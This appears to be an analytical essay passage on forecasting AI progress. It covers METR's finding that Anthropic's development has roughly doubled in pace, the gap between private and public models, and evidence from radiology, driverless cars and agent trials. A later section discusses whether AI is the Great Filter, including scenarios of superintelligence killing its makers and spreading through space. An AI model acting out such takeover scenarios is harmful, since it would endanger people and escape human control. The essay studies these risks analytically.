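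METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but companies also use computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. A company that greatly increased its experiments or research staff could speed up while its training compute grew as before. METR saw data on many of these inputs and still thought AI was the main cause. But it lists non-AI factors among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration, and the public can't compare the effect of AI with the effect of those factors.

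Anthropic's index covers work that a program or a language model can grade. METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to vaguer work, and its own tests had found AI much weaker at tasks that need judgement. This doubt only partly limits the study, because much AI research consists of checkable tasks such as making code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities are enough for AI to keep speeding up its own development, so AI research could accelerate greatly without AI's usefulness elsewhere growing much faster.

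METR also gives reasons why its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data, so an average over the whole year would understate them. Further automation could raise them again. Gains on the index have also sometimes understated practical gains.

These doubts leave the direction of the change fairly secure but its size very uncertain. The size matters a great deal to a forecaster, because a milestone four years away at the old pace is a little over two years away at 1.9 times that pace and nearly three at 1.4 times. If the pace keeps rising, both estimates are too late.

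### What forecasters had expected

Few outside forecasters had predicted a doubling. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi, who was surprised that people were so surprised. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR said that a speedup as low as 1.3 times, the top of his range, would not surprise it.

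Early in 2026, when METR's time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, and the paper argued that these increases would have to end once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of their budgets. The prediction was reasonable and may still prove right in 2027, but by October METR had found no sign that Anthropic was running into such a limit.

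The company had already estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's study, and 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. Zvi therefore made only small changes to his own forecasts. He argues that people who made large changes were right to do so but must have made a mistake earlier. That is too harsh on some of them. A company that benefits from looking fast deserves less weight than outsiders who have seen the data and say the same thing, so outside confirmation can reasonably change a forecast.

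Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded from the study and from Anthropic's safety policy that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures on how much of its research Claude leads, and projected that Claude would lead most research by mid-2027 and that research would be close to fully automated by the end of that year. He noted that this agreed with other methods. Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or progress could meet a bottleneck.

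These extrapolations extend a curve from its steepest part, so they are vulnerable to the problem in the first table. They also forecast automation, which leads to runaway progress only if the loop's strength exceeds 1. The AI Futures Project's new dates depend on the same study as Todd's, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they relied on separate evidence.

### What outsiders can't see

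Forecasters normally extend trends in models that companies have released. METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 documentation because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026. In informal polls, staff using the most capable of them estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because staff answered quickly and one person's speed is different from a company's.

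The gap between the best private model and the best public one grows when progress speeds up. If a company keeps each model private for three months and the index rises by 15 points a year, outsiders are about four points behind. If the pace then doubles, the gap grows to between seven and eight points over the next three months, while public releases still show the old pace. After that, outsiders need several more releases to tell whether the pace has changed or one model was unusually good.

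Peter Wildeford, another forecaster, adds that companies can run their models with far more computing power than outside users can afford, so an outside tester with the same model might underestimate what it can do inside the company.

Company reports only partly fill this gap. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR thought a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. The report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

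Anthropic published another risk report in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After comparing the public report with a private version, METR concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The public report was a careful source, but a forecaster who relied on it would have been misled about the pace.

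Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's study, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He also said the details were commercially sensitive and promised a company report on the pace of progress within weeks.

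His argument about risk has some force, but it doesn't apply to all the information forecasters need. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for figures they think can be shared, such as how research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Aggregate figures like these would narrow the range in the second table without revealing how any method works. Until companies publish them, an outside forecaster has to rely on what a company chooses to release or on the judgement of the few people it lets in. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR, so it had an interest in how people saw its progress.

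### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast of AI progress can affect that progress by changing how much money and effort people put into AI. Lighthill's 1973 report prompted funding cuts that helped to cause the slow decade that followed, so it is hard to judge the report by that decade.

Forecasts of rapid progress can speed up development by attracting investors and staff, or slow it by alarming people. On 12 September 2026, during METR's visit, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it, according to The Indian Express. McCandlish said METR's study began because Anthropic expected progress to keep accelerating. If such findings lead companies or governments to slow development,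 a forecast that AI will automate research in 2027 could turn out wrong because people believed it.

Some forecasters therefore state their dates on the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down, as the AI Futures Project did with its November dates. This separates a technical question about what AI research can achieve from a political one about what people will allow. A reader who wants to know what will actually happen has to put the two back together. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development, and a 20% chance if somebody does. If she thinks a slowdown is 30% likely, her overall forecast is

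0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

Someone who thinks a slowdown is 70% likely would get 32% from the same technical forecast. A forecast date that depends on a condition is incomplete without the probability that the condition holds, and most headlines leave out both the condition and its probability.

Conditions also make forecasts harder to score. If a slowdown happens, nobody can tell whether the forecast would have come true without it. Forecasters and critics may disagree about whether a short pause or a delayed release counts as a slowdown, so the forecast needs to define the condition as carefully as the milestone.

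Scoring forecasts only in cases where nobody deliberately slows AI development creates a bias. Imagine 100 possible futures in which, without intervention, progress would be fast in 50 and slow in the other 50. People intervene to slow development in 60% of the fast futures, because these are alarming, and in 10% of the slow ones. That leaves 20 fast futures and 45 slow ones to score. Progress is fast in only 31% of these, so a forecaster who had correctly given fast progress an even chance would seem to have overestimated it.

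## Do forecasts of capability predict the effects on work and the economy?

A forecaster who correctly predicts that AI will speed up its own development still has to work out what that will change outside the laboratory. The commentator Richard Hanania distinguishes two predictions that people in the industry often make together: that AI will get much better very fast, and that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly come true, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) similarly notes that AI passed the popular version of the Turing test after decades of anticipation, and "not much about the world changed".

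### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

His remark contained forecasts about reading images and about jobs. The one about images was too early but not absurd. In 2017 researchers at Stanford reported that a neural network had detected pneumonia in chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. By 2025 American regulators had cleared several hundred AI tools for radiology. Most of these do one task on one kind of scan, though, and they are often less accurate on scans from different machines or patients.

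Hinton's forecast about radiologists' jobs failed. American hospitals offered a record of about 1,200 radiology training places in 2025. The Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists that year, 55% more than in 2016, according to the *New York Times*. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only reading images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

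Besides reading scans, radiologists decide which scan a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors and carry out procedures. Suppose reading takes a third of their time and AI halves it. Each radiologist can then handle 20% more patients, so hospitals need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grows by less than 20%. Faster reading may itself increase the number of scans by making them cheaper. American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so hospitals that acted on the forecast and stopped training them in 2016 would have had fewer new ones from about 2021, during a shortage.

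Forecasts of driverless cars also ranged from what the technology could do to how far it would spread.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will ride in driverless cars within five years | Waymo, Google's sister company, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Driverless cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | Almost none in 2021 |
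| Ford, 2016 | A car with no steering wheel will enter ride services in 2021 | Ford closed its driverless-car venture in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in June 2025, with safety monitors on board |

Brin's forecast was about three years too early. Zimmer's prediction that self-driving cars would replace drivers missed by much more. In spring 2025 Waymo provided about 250,000 paid rides a week in a few American cities, a tiny share of the market.

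Even the forecasts of what the cars could do were too early, unlike recent forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics and programming. One reason is the reliability that driving demands. A programmer can throw away a bad answer from a language model, but a passenger cannot throw away a crash. Proving reliability also takes a long time. Americans suffer about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars were exactly that dangerous, the chance of covering M hundred million miles without a death would be

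chance = e^(−1.3 × M)

If a company's driverless cars were as deadly as human drivers, they would have about a 5% chance of driving 230 million miles without a death. The company would need about that many miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars were safer. Waymo did not pass 100 million driverless miles until 2025. Injuries are more common than deaths, so counting them gives an answer sooner, but the cars still have to drive enough miles to provide the evidence.

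### What happened when METR timed programmers

Programmers need no licence to use a new tool and can usually undo its mistakes, so AI should help them sooner than it helps radiologists. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of whether AI helped 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, most of which would take an hour or two, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

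The developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had saved them about 20%. Economists and machine-learning researchers whom METR asked for forecasts expected savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The trial was small, and METR's 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The developers also knew their own code unusually well, so an AI assistant could help them less than it could help a newcomer. Neither point explains why they still believed, after doing the work, that AI had sped them up. Much of the evidence that AI is speeding up research at AI companies comes from staff estimates of their own productivity, which could be wrong in the same way.

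The tools have improved since then. In February 2026, METR reported on a second trial, in which developers from the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI and newly recruited developers about 4% faster. Both confidence intervals included zero effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because some developers would not take part if they might have to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and these were probably the tasks on which AI helped most. METR decided to change the design because developers had come to rely on the tools so much that a fair comparison was hard to arrange.

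### Minutes at work, hours on benchmarks

AI companies can observe how their agents perform on the work that staff give them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* presented the first detailed figures of this kind. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at its researchers' tasks, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person.

The futurist Ramez Naam pointed out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the agents had succeeded without help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and he put their 80% time horizon at roughly 15 minutes. In November he repeated the comparison with newer data in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. After an adjustment in the agents' favour, he put the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extending METR's chart with Epoch AI's index gives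 horizons of roughly six and nine hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

OpenAI emphasised different numbers in its November update, the second *Research acceleration* report (2026). The company estimated that between March and October the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. We can fit METR's S-shaped curve to the two figures for each month, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

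| Time horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

This calculation is crude, especially in the bottom row, where it extrapolates from two points to much shorter tasks. But it suggests why OpenAI and Naam can describe similar data so differently. The horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, slightly slower than the roughly four months researchers have measured on benchmarks, while the horizon at 80% success barely grew. The agents got much better at long tasks but still failed at a fair share of short ones. A forecast of how much work people can hand over without checking depends more on the horizon at 80% success or higher.

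OpenAI also warned that researchers had changed which tasks they delegate, which may account for part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers who learn what agents are good at will choose more suitable tasks, so the success rate can rise even if the agents stay the same. It can also fall if growing trust leads people to delegate harder work.

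Google was more cautious about its own progress. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated it from end to end. That conclusion relied on a survey of only 12 senior staff. AI writes more than 75% of the company's production code, according to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). Yet in September staff handed only 11.9% of code changes entirely to agents, up from 7.5% in April, and people had to edit the rest. Scores on Google's internal index of 92 tests have risen about 30% faster since April than before, but the difference is not statistically significant. Around the time of the report, Brin said that Google was starting on the path to recursive self-improvement.

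### How much of the gap comes from ambiguous tasks?

Much real work is less clearly defined than benchmark tasks. Lee notes that the goal can change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did the job well. A researcher may also give an agent a request that is too vague to carry out, or a problem that nobody could solve.

Naam tried to allow for this by adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the tools the agents use, which is why his 16 minutes is higher than OpenAI's own data imply. He concluded that the remaining uncertainty about these adjustments would not change the overall picture much. OpenAI's method gives his conclusion some support, because in September it left out tasks whose outcome its classifier could not determine. Those tasks were probably vaguer than average, so the published success rates may already exclude some of the most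 ambiguous work.

The agents' results on different kinds of work also suggest that ambiguity is only part of the explanation. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Code for those systems has to fit into a large existing system, but whether it works is not usually a matter of taste. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives results for broader categories, which ranged from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure, with analysis at 58%.

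Differences in how people measure the length of a task may matter more. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert who knows the project could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's lengths reflect its own experts' speed, a task it counts as 16 minutes could take more than two hours on METR's scale. A full tenfold correction would shrink the gap from 33-fold to about threefold at OpenAI and from 41-fold to about fourfold at Google. If task lengths double every four months, benchmarks would then be only seven or eight months ahead of real work. Naam accepts that some correction is due but thinks the gaps are too large for it to explain.

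Whether to remove ambiguous tasks depends on what the forecast is for. A comparison of a model's ability on two sets of tasks should leave out the impossible ones, but a forecast of the effect on jobs should keep the vague ones, because working out what a manager meant is part of most jobs. People currently do this work for AI agents. In September, OpenAI reported that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

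A system with a short horizon can still be valuable. In an informal OpenAI poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer equipped with a 2024 model. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. A few heavy users can account for a lot of spending, which may help explain why AI companies' revenue has beaten forecasts while most people's work has changed slowly.

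### What economists expect

Ezra Karger and colleagues (2026) asked people to forecast economic growth under three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. According to the investment strategist Joachim Klement in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

| AI progress to 2030 | Expected effect on growth |
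|---|---|
| Slow | Essentially none |
| Moderate | An extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year |
| Rapid | A substantial increase, but to no more than 4% a year except among industry specialists |

An extra 0.2 percentage points of annual growth would make the economy about 1% larger after five years than it would otherwise be. If growth rose from 2% to 4%, the economy would be about 10% larger over the same period, a historic change for a rich country but far short of what many company leaders describe.

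The design separates disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about how much growth that progress would bring, which a single growth forecast would mix together. Someone who underestimated AI's progress in 2026 should now give the rapid scenario a higher probability, but has no direct reason to change the growth they expect within it. Errors in forecasting benchmark scores therefore do not affect most of the economists' caution.

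Klement attributes the AI specialists' higher estimates partly to self-interest. The specialists may instead know more, as AI experts did about benchmarks in the 2022 tournament. But the climate experts in that tournament were less accurate than the superforecasters, and the climate questions were closer to a forecast of economic effects. The medians also don't show the range of views. Klement finds enormous disagreement about the rapid scenario, with views ranging from AI dominating the whole economy to rapid technical progress with little economic effect.

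The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on an unchanged Census Bureau question. If the odds kept growing at that rate, half of firms would use AI by about the end of 2029. This measure counts a firm that uses AI to draft a few emails the same as one that has rebuilt its operations. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents in 2026, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

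### Does AI research have to wait for the economy?

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a general reason to expect AI's economic effects to lag behind its capabilities. A new method has to become a useful product, people have to start using it, and organisations then have to reorganise their work around it. Better models directly speed up only the first step. The others depend on habits, contracts, laws and liability, and are slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades, as it did with electricity.

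Radiology fits this account well. So does the most common mistake forecasters make about effects, which is to assume that a system will replace the people who do a task as soon as it can do the task itself. But in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk, Narayanan said the account holds unless there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement.

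Critics think that exception may be close. An AI company that automates its own research is the user of its own product. It needs no outside customers, no regulator's approval and no hospital willing to change its routines, so most of the delays in the argument don't apply. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before shows that AI can speed up one industry while the rest of the economy changes little. Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the firm Gladstone AI that full recursive self-improvement would begin within three to 12 months, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*. They know the systems well, but people in their position have often expected general milestones too soon.

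*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, describes a test of how close AI is to doing research alone. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The researchers rejected both papers that the agents produced. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers but soon dropped them because of poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half the budget unspent. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents mostly added caveats.

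Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But the result is consistent with what OpenAI's researchers said about their models. Those who worked on the main training stage of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, said people had come up with all its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long, according to Infobae.

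According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not establish how much of it is due to AI. Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, but by Cunningham and colleagues' figures it has more than half the required strength.

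If the critics are right and AI research becomes fully automated, forecasters would still have to predict how quickly the results reach everyone else. Narayanan argues that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. A far more capable system might shorten some of the delays, for example by learning a company's procedures without help or by designing a tool that works on every hospital's scanners. It could do less about the time regulators take to trust it, or about the 230 million miles.

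## Does the difficulty of forecasting make AI a likely Great Filter?

Slow adoption may give people time to adjust to AI even when forecasters misjudge how fast it improves. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett argues that AI may instead develop too fast for any civilisation to prepare for it, and that this could explain why astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere. His argument builds on an older one about this lack of evidence.

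### From a silent sky to a filter

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos about alien civilisations, "Where are they?" Our galaxy has around 100 billion stars, so even if civilisations rarely arise, there should be many of them, and we should have seen some trace of one. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between this expectation and the lack of any such trace.

Distance doesn't explain why we see no alien civilisations. *Where Are They?* (Bostrom, 2008) considers AI-controlled spacecraft that build copies of themselves from materials they find. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so such probes could reach every planet in it within a couple of million years at a tenth of the speed of light, or within about 20 million years at a hundredth of the speed of light. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, so a civilisation on one of them could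 have had time to do this. A single civilisation that chose to expand would be enough to fill the galaxy with probes, even if no others did.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) considers this silence in *The Great Filter*, which lists nine stages on the way from lifeless matter to a civilisation that visibly changes much of the universe. They include the first molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sex, large-brained animals that use tools, our present stage and the final expansion. The visible universe has about 10^22 stars, and none seems to have produced such an expansion. The chance that any given star will do so must therefore be roughly one in 10^22 or less, and at least one stage must be far less likely than it looks. Hanson calls this barrier the Great Filter.

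### Behind us or ahead of us

If the filter is behind us, perhaps because life almost never begins, humanity has already passed the improbable step. If it is ahead, nearly every civilisation that reaches our stage fails, and we have no reason to think we will be luckier. In 1996 a member of an online discussion suggested that the filter might lie ahead and involve dangerous AI. Hanson replied in *Re: The Great Filter* (1996) that a filter ahead would leave humanity about one chance in 10^20 of spreading through space.

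For this reason Bostrom hopes Mars is lifeless. If life began independently on two planets around one star, it has probably begun millions of times across the galaxy, so the filter must come after life begins. Fossils of complex animals would be worse news than fossils of bacteria, because they would show that more of the stages are easy. Hanson adds that we would learn little from finding life on Mars if it had started on one planet and travelled to the other.

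The history of life on Earth is a poor guide to how improbable each stage was, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where life arose. Bostrom treats a long delay, such as the roughly 1.8 billion years complex cells took to evolve from simple ones, as a sign that a stage was difficult. Hanson shows why a delay can't reveal how difficult a stage was. Suppose a burglar has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. He will almost always fail. In the rare cases where he succeeds, the last three locks take him about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, although the last normally takes 100 times as long as the third.

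Hanson thinks most of the filter probably lies in biology. One version of his estimate has 11 difficult steps, each with about a 1% chance of success, for a combined chance of one in 10^22. The last step is humanity's own survival and expansion, so even this fairly optimistic estimate gives us only about a 1% chance of surviving and expanding.

### Why Garrett suspects AI

Garrett assumes that other technological civilisations arise in the galaxy and that each develops AI early in its technical history. In his scenario, rival groups turn AI into weapons, and AI makes decisions so quickly that a conflict could escalate into nuclear war. Superintelligence may come later. It might no longer need its makers, might treat their use of energy and space as a nuisance, and could kill them, for example with an engineered virus.

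A species living on several planets could survive a disaster on one and learn from it. But Garrett expects AI to arrive before a species can settle other planets, because software can improve almost without physical limits, while settlers need energy, materials and protection from a harsh environment. He thinks superintelligence may be only decades away, and self-sustaining settlements many decades or even centuries. If the same is true everywhere, almost all civilisations would collapse within about 100 to 200 years of becoming detectable.

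He checks this lifetime against the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy are sending out radio signals at any one time:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

The first three terms are the number of stars that form each year, the share of stars that have planets, and the number of suitable planets around each star that has them. Astronomers know these fairly well, and Garrett puts their product at 0.1 a year. The next three are the shares of suitable planets on which life, then intelligence, then detectable technology arises. Garrett uses 0.1 for their product, a value he calls highly optimistic. L is the number of years a civilisation remains detectable.

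- L = 100 years: N = 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1
- L = 200 years: N = 0.1 × 0.1 × 200 = 2

Radio telescopes cover only small patches of sky, so they could easily miss one or two civilisations. Garrett concludes that a lifetime this short is consistent with the failure to detect anyone.

But many other combinations of values also fit a quiet sky. Garrett notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude below 0.1 for the chance that life, intelligence and technology all arise. If that chance is one in a million, civilisations would have to last ten million years for the Drake equation to give even one at a time, and the sky would be quiet even if AI destroyed none of them. A civilisation could also be detectable for only a short time without dying early. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) argues that accelerating technology shrinks the window in which astronomers could detect a civilisation.

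### Arriving first and arriving unforeseen

Garrett argues that AI arrives before a species can settle other planets, and that civilisations fail to foresee what AI will do early enough to prepare. Only the second claim depends on how well anyone can forecast.

A forecasting error too small to change the expected order of events can still leave people no time to prepare. Suppose that AI able to destroy its makers arrives in 2040 and the first self-sustaining settlement on another planet in 2150. A forecast that is wrong by 30 years about either date still puts AI first. But if people need 20 years to prepare and expect this AI in 2070, they will start in 2050, ten years after it arrives.

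Human forecasters have made errors of about this size. Surveyed AI researchers' forecast of when AI would solve a famous mathematics problem may have been 28 years too late. However, the pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s expected AI too soon, and a civilisation that makes that mistake has more time to prepare than it thinks.

Garrett writes that all technical civilisations will probably "significantly miscalculate" the effects of AI, because technology has never changed so fast. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objects that the word "probable" reflects our own outlook. Garrett has no evidence about how other species forecast, and forecasters can use more than precedent. Szilard imagined a nuclear chain reaction nine years before one happened, although physicists then had no precedent for it.

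Failure to cooperate may be a bigger problem than poor foresight. Garrett expects regulation of AI to be very difficult, if not impossible, because countries have different priorities, some would bend the rules, and researchers are spread across the world. Countries could fail for these reasons even with a perfect forecast. If he is right, civilisations die because they can't cooperate, and better forecasting would help only by giving them longer to try. A civilisation that AI took by surprise could also survive if its AI happened to be harmless.

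The claim that AI comes first is stronger, partly because, as Garrett notes, AI will probably be a key tool for settling space. A species might even need it to leave its planet. But our evidence comes from one planet, and a species with weaker gravity and a habitable world nearby might settle that world before building a computer. Settlement may also protect a species less than Garrett hopes. A reader of Centauri Dreams points out that superintelligent machines could reach a colony before the settlers did, because they can withstand more acceleration.

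### How strong the filter must be

To be the Great Filter, a danger must destroy almost all civilisations, not just most of them. Bostrom argues that asteroid strikes are poor candidates because some civilisations would escape them by luck, and one of those could go on to fill the galaxy. He thinks the most likely danger of the right kind is a technology that virtually every civilisation discovers and that almost always destroys its discoverer. AI might be such a technology, but it would have to destroy very nearly every civilisation that developed it.

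Garrett's own figures show how extreme. If the galaxy produces 0.01 civilisations a year, it has produced about 100 million over ten billion years. Each had some chance p of escaping the filter and spreading visibly. If K civilisations reached that stage, and their fates were independent, then

chance that none escapes = (1 − p)^K ≈ e^(−K × p)

The same calculation gives the number of miles driverless cars must cover without a death. When p is well above 1/K, an empty galaxy is very unlikely. The table shows what happens if AI stops 99% of civilisations, and how small p must be for an empty galaxy to have a 50% chance.

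| Civilisations that reach our stage | Expected to escape if 99% fail | Chance that none escapes if 99% fail | Escape chance that makes an empty galaxy 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% | 7% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% | 0.07% |
| 100 million | 1 million | Practically zero | 0.0000007% |

A short lifetime therefore explains the lack of radio signals much better than it explains the lack of visitors. A civilisation's signals stop when it dies, so we could detect only those alive at the right time. But settlements can last, so a short lifetime would fail to explain the lack of visitors if even one civilisation had survived long enough to spread at any time in the past few billion years.

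If failure to forecast AI were the Great Filter, nearly every civilisation would have to fail at it. If only one in 1,000 out of 100 million civilisations saw AI coming and prepared well enough to survive, 100,000 would still be free to spread. Humans seem capable of some foresight. In 1965 I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, in 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that such machines could end humankind, and many AI researchers now take the risk of extinction seriously. Other forecasters missed a great deal, but the filter would have to stop even civilisations where some members gave early warning.

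Humanity is also only one sample, and its outcome is still unknown. Even if people completely failed to prepare for AI, we could not infer from that whether 90% of civilisations fail or 99.999999%. Only the higher rate would explain an empty galaxy if 100 million civilisations had once existed in it.

A filter this strong also undermines Garrett's advice that governments regulate AI and settle other planets quickly. Among 100 million civilisations, many would presumably have thought of the same precautions, so if almost none survived, the precautions don't work. His advice makes more sense if AI is an ordinary danger that some civilisations avoid by being careful.

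Several weaker dangers can add up to a strong filter. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that no single barrier is needed, because survival over long periods is unlikely in a generally dangerous universe. Eight independent hazards that each stop 90% of civilisations would let through only one in 100 million. An AI disaster that stopped 99% would have the same effect as two of those hazards, so it could destroy nearly every civilisation that faced it and still explain only part of why we see no others.

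### Would the AI itself be visible?

The main objection to Garrett is that an AI that can replace its makers should also be able to spread. Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, builds on Hanson's remark that the future disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". An AI that kills its makers and then fills the galaxy has passed through the filter in their place. Lewis concludes that the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less they should expect hostile AI to be the main threat. Someone sure that hostile AI is the main threat should conclude that few civilisations get as far as building it.

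Garrett partly concedes the point. He writes that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. He takes the absence of any such civilisation as further support for a filter that stops everyone within a few centuries. That absence supports a filter, but it is evidence against superintelligence being the cause, unless the machines die too.

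Some of Garrett's disasters would destroy the machines too. If armies give AI control of weapons and it starts a nuclear war, the war could destroy people and their computers before superintelligence exists. This avoids the objection, but such wars would have to happen in almost every civilisation and leave nobody able to rebuild. Bostrom points out that a collapse lasting 1,000 years hardly matters when some civilisations have had hundreds of millions of years to recover.

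Readers debated other replies under a copy of Lewis's post, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*. One is that machines might expand at almost the speed of light, so young civilisations would see an empty sky until shortly before the machines arrived. Probes crossing the whole galaxy at 99.9% of the speed of light would arrive only 100 years after the first light from their departure. At 99% the warning would be about 1,000 years, and at 10% about 900,000.

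This reply explains why we would see no machines approaching, but not why they have not already come. Machines expanding at this speed would cross the galaxy in about 100,000 years, and other civilisations could have had a head start of hundreds of millions of years. If such machines were common, they would have overrun most planets long ago, and a civilisation appearing as late as ours on an untouched planet would be a rare exception.

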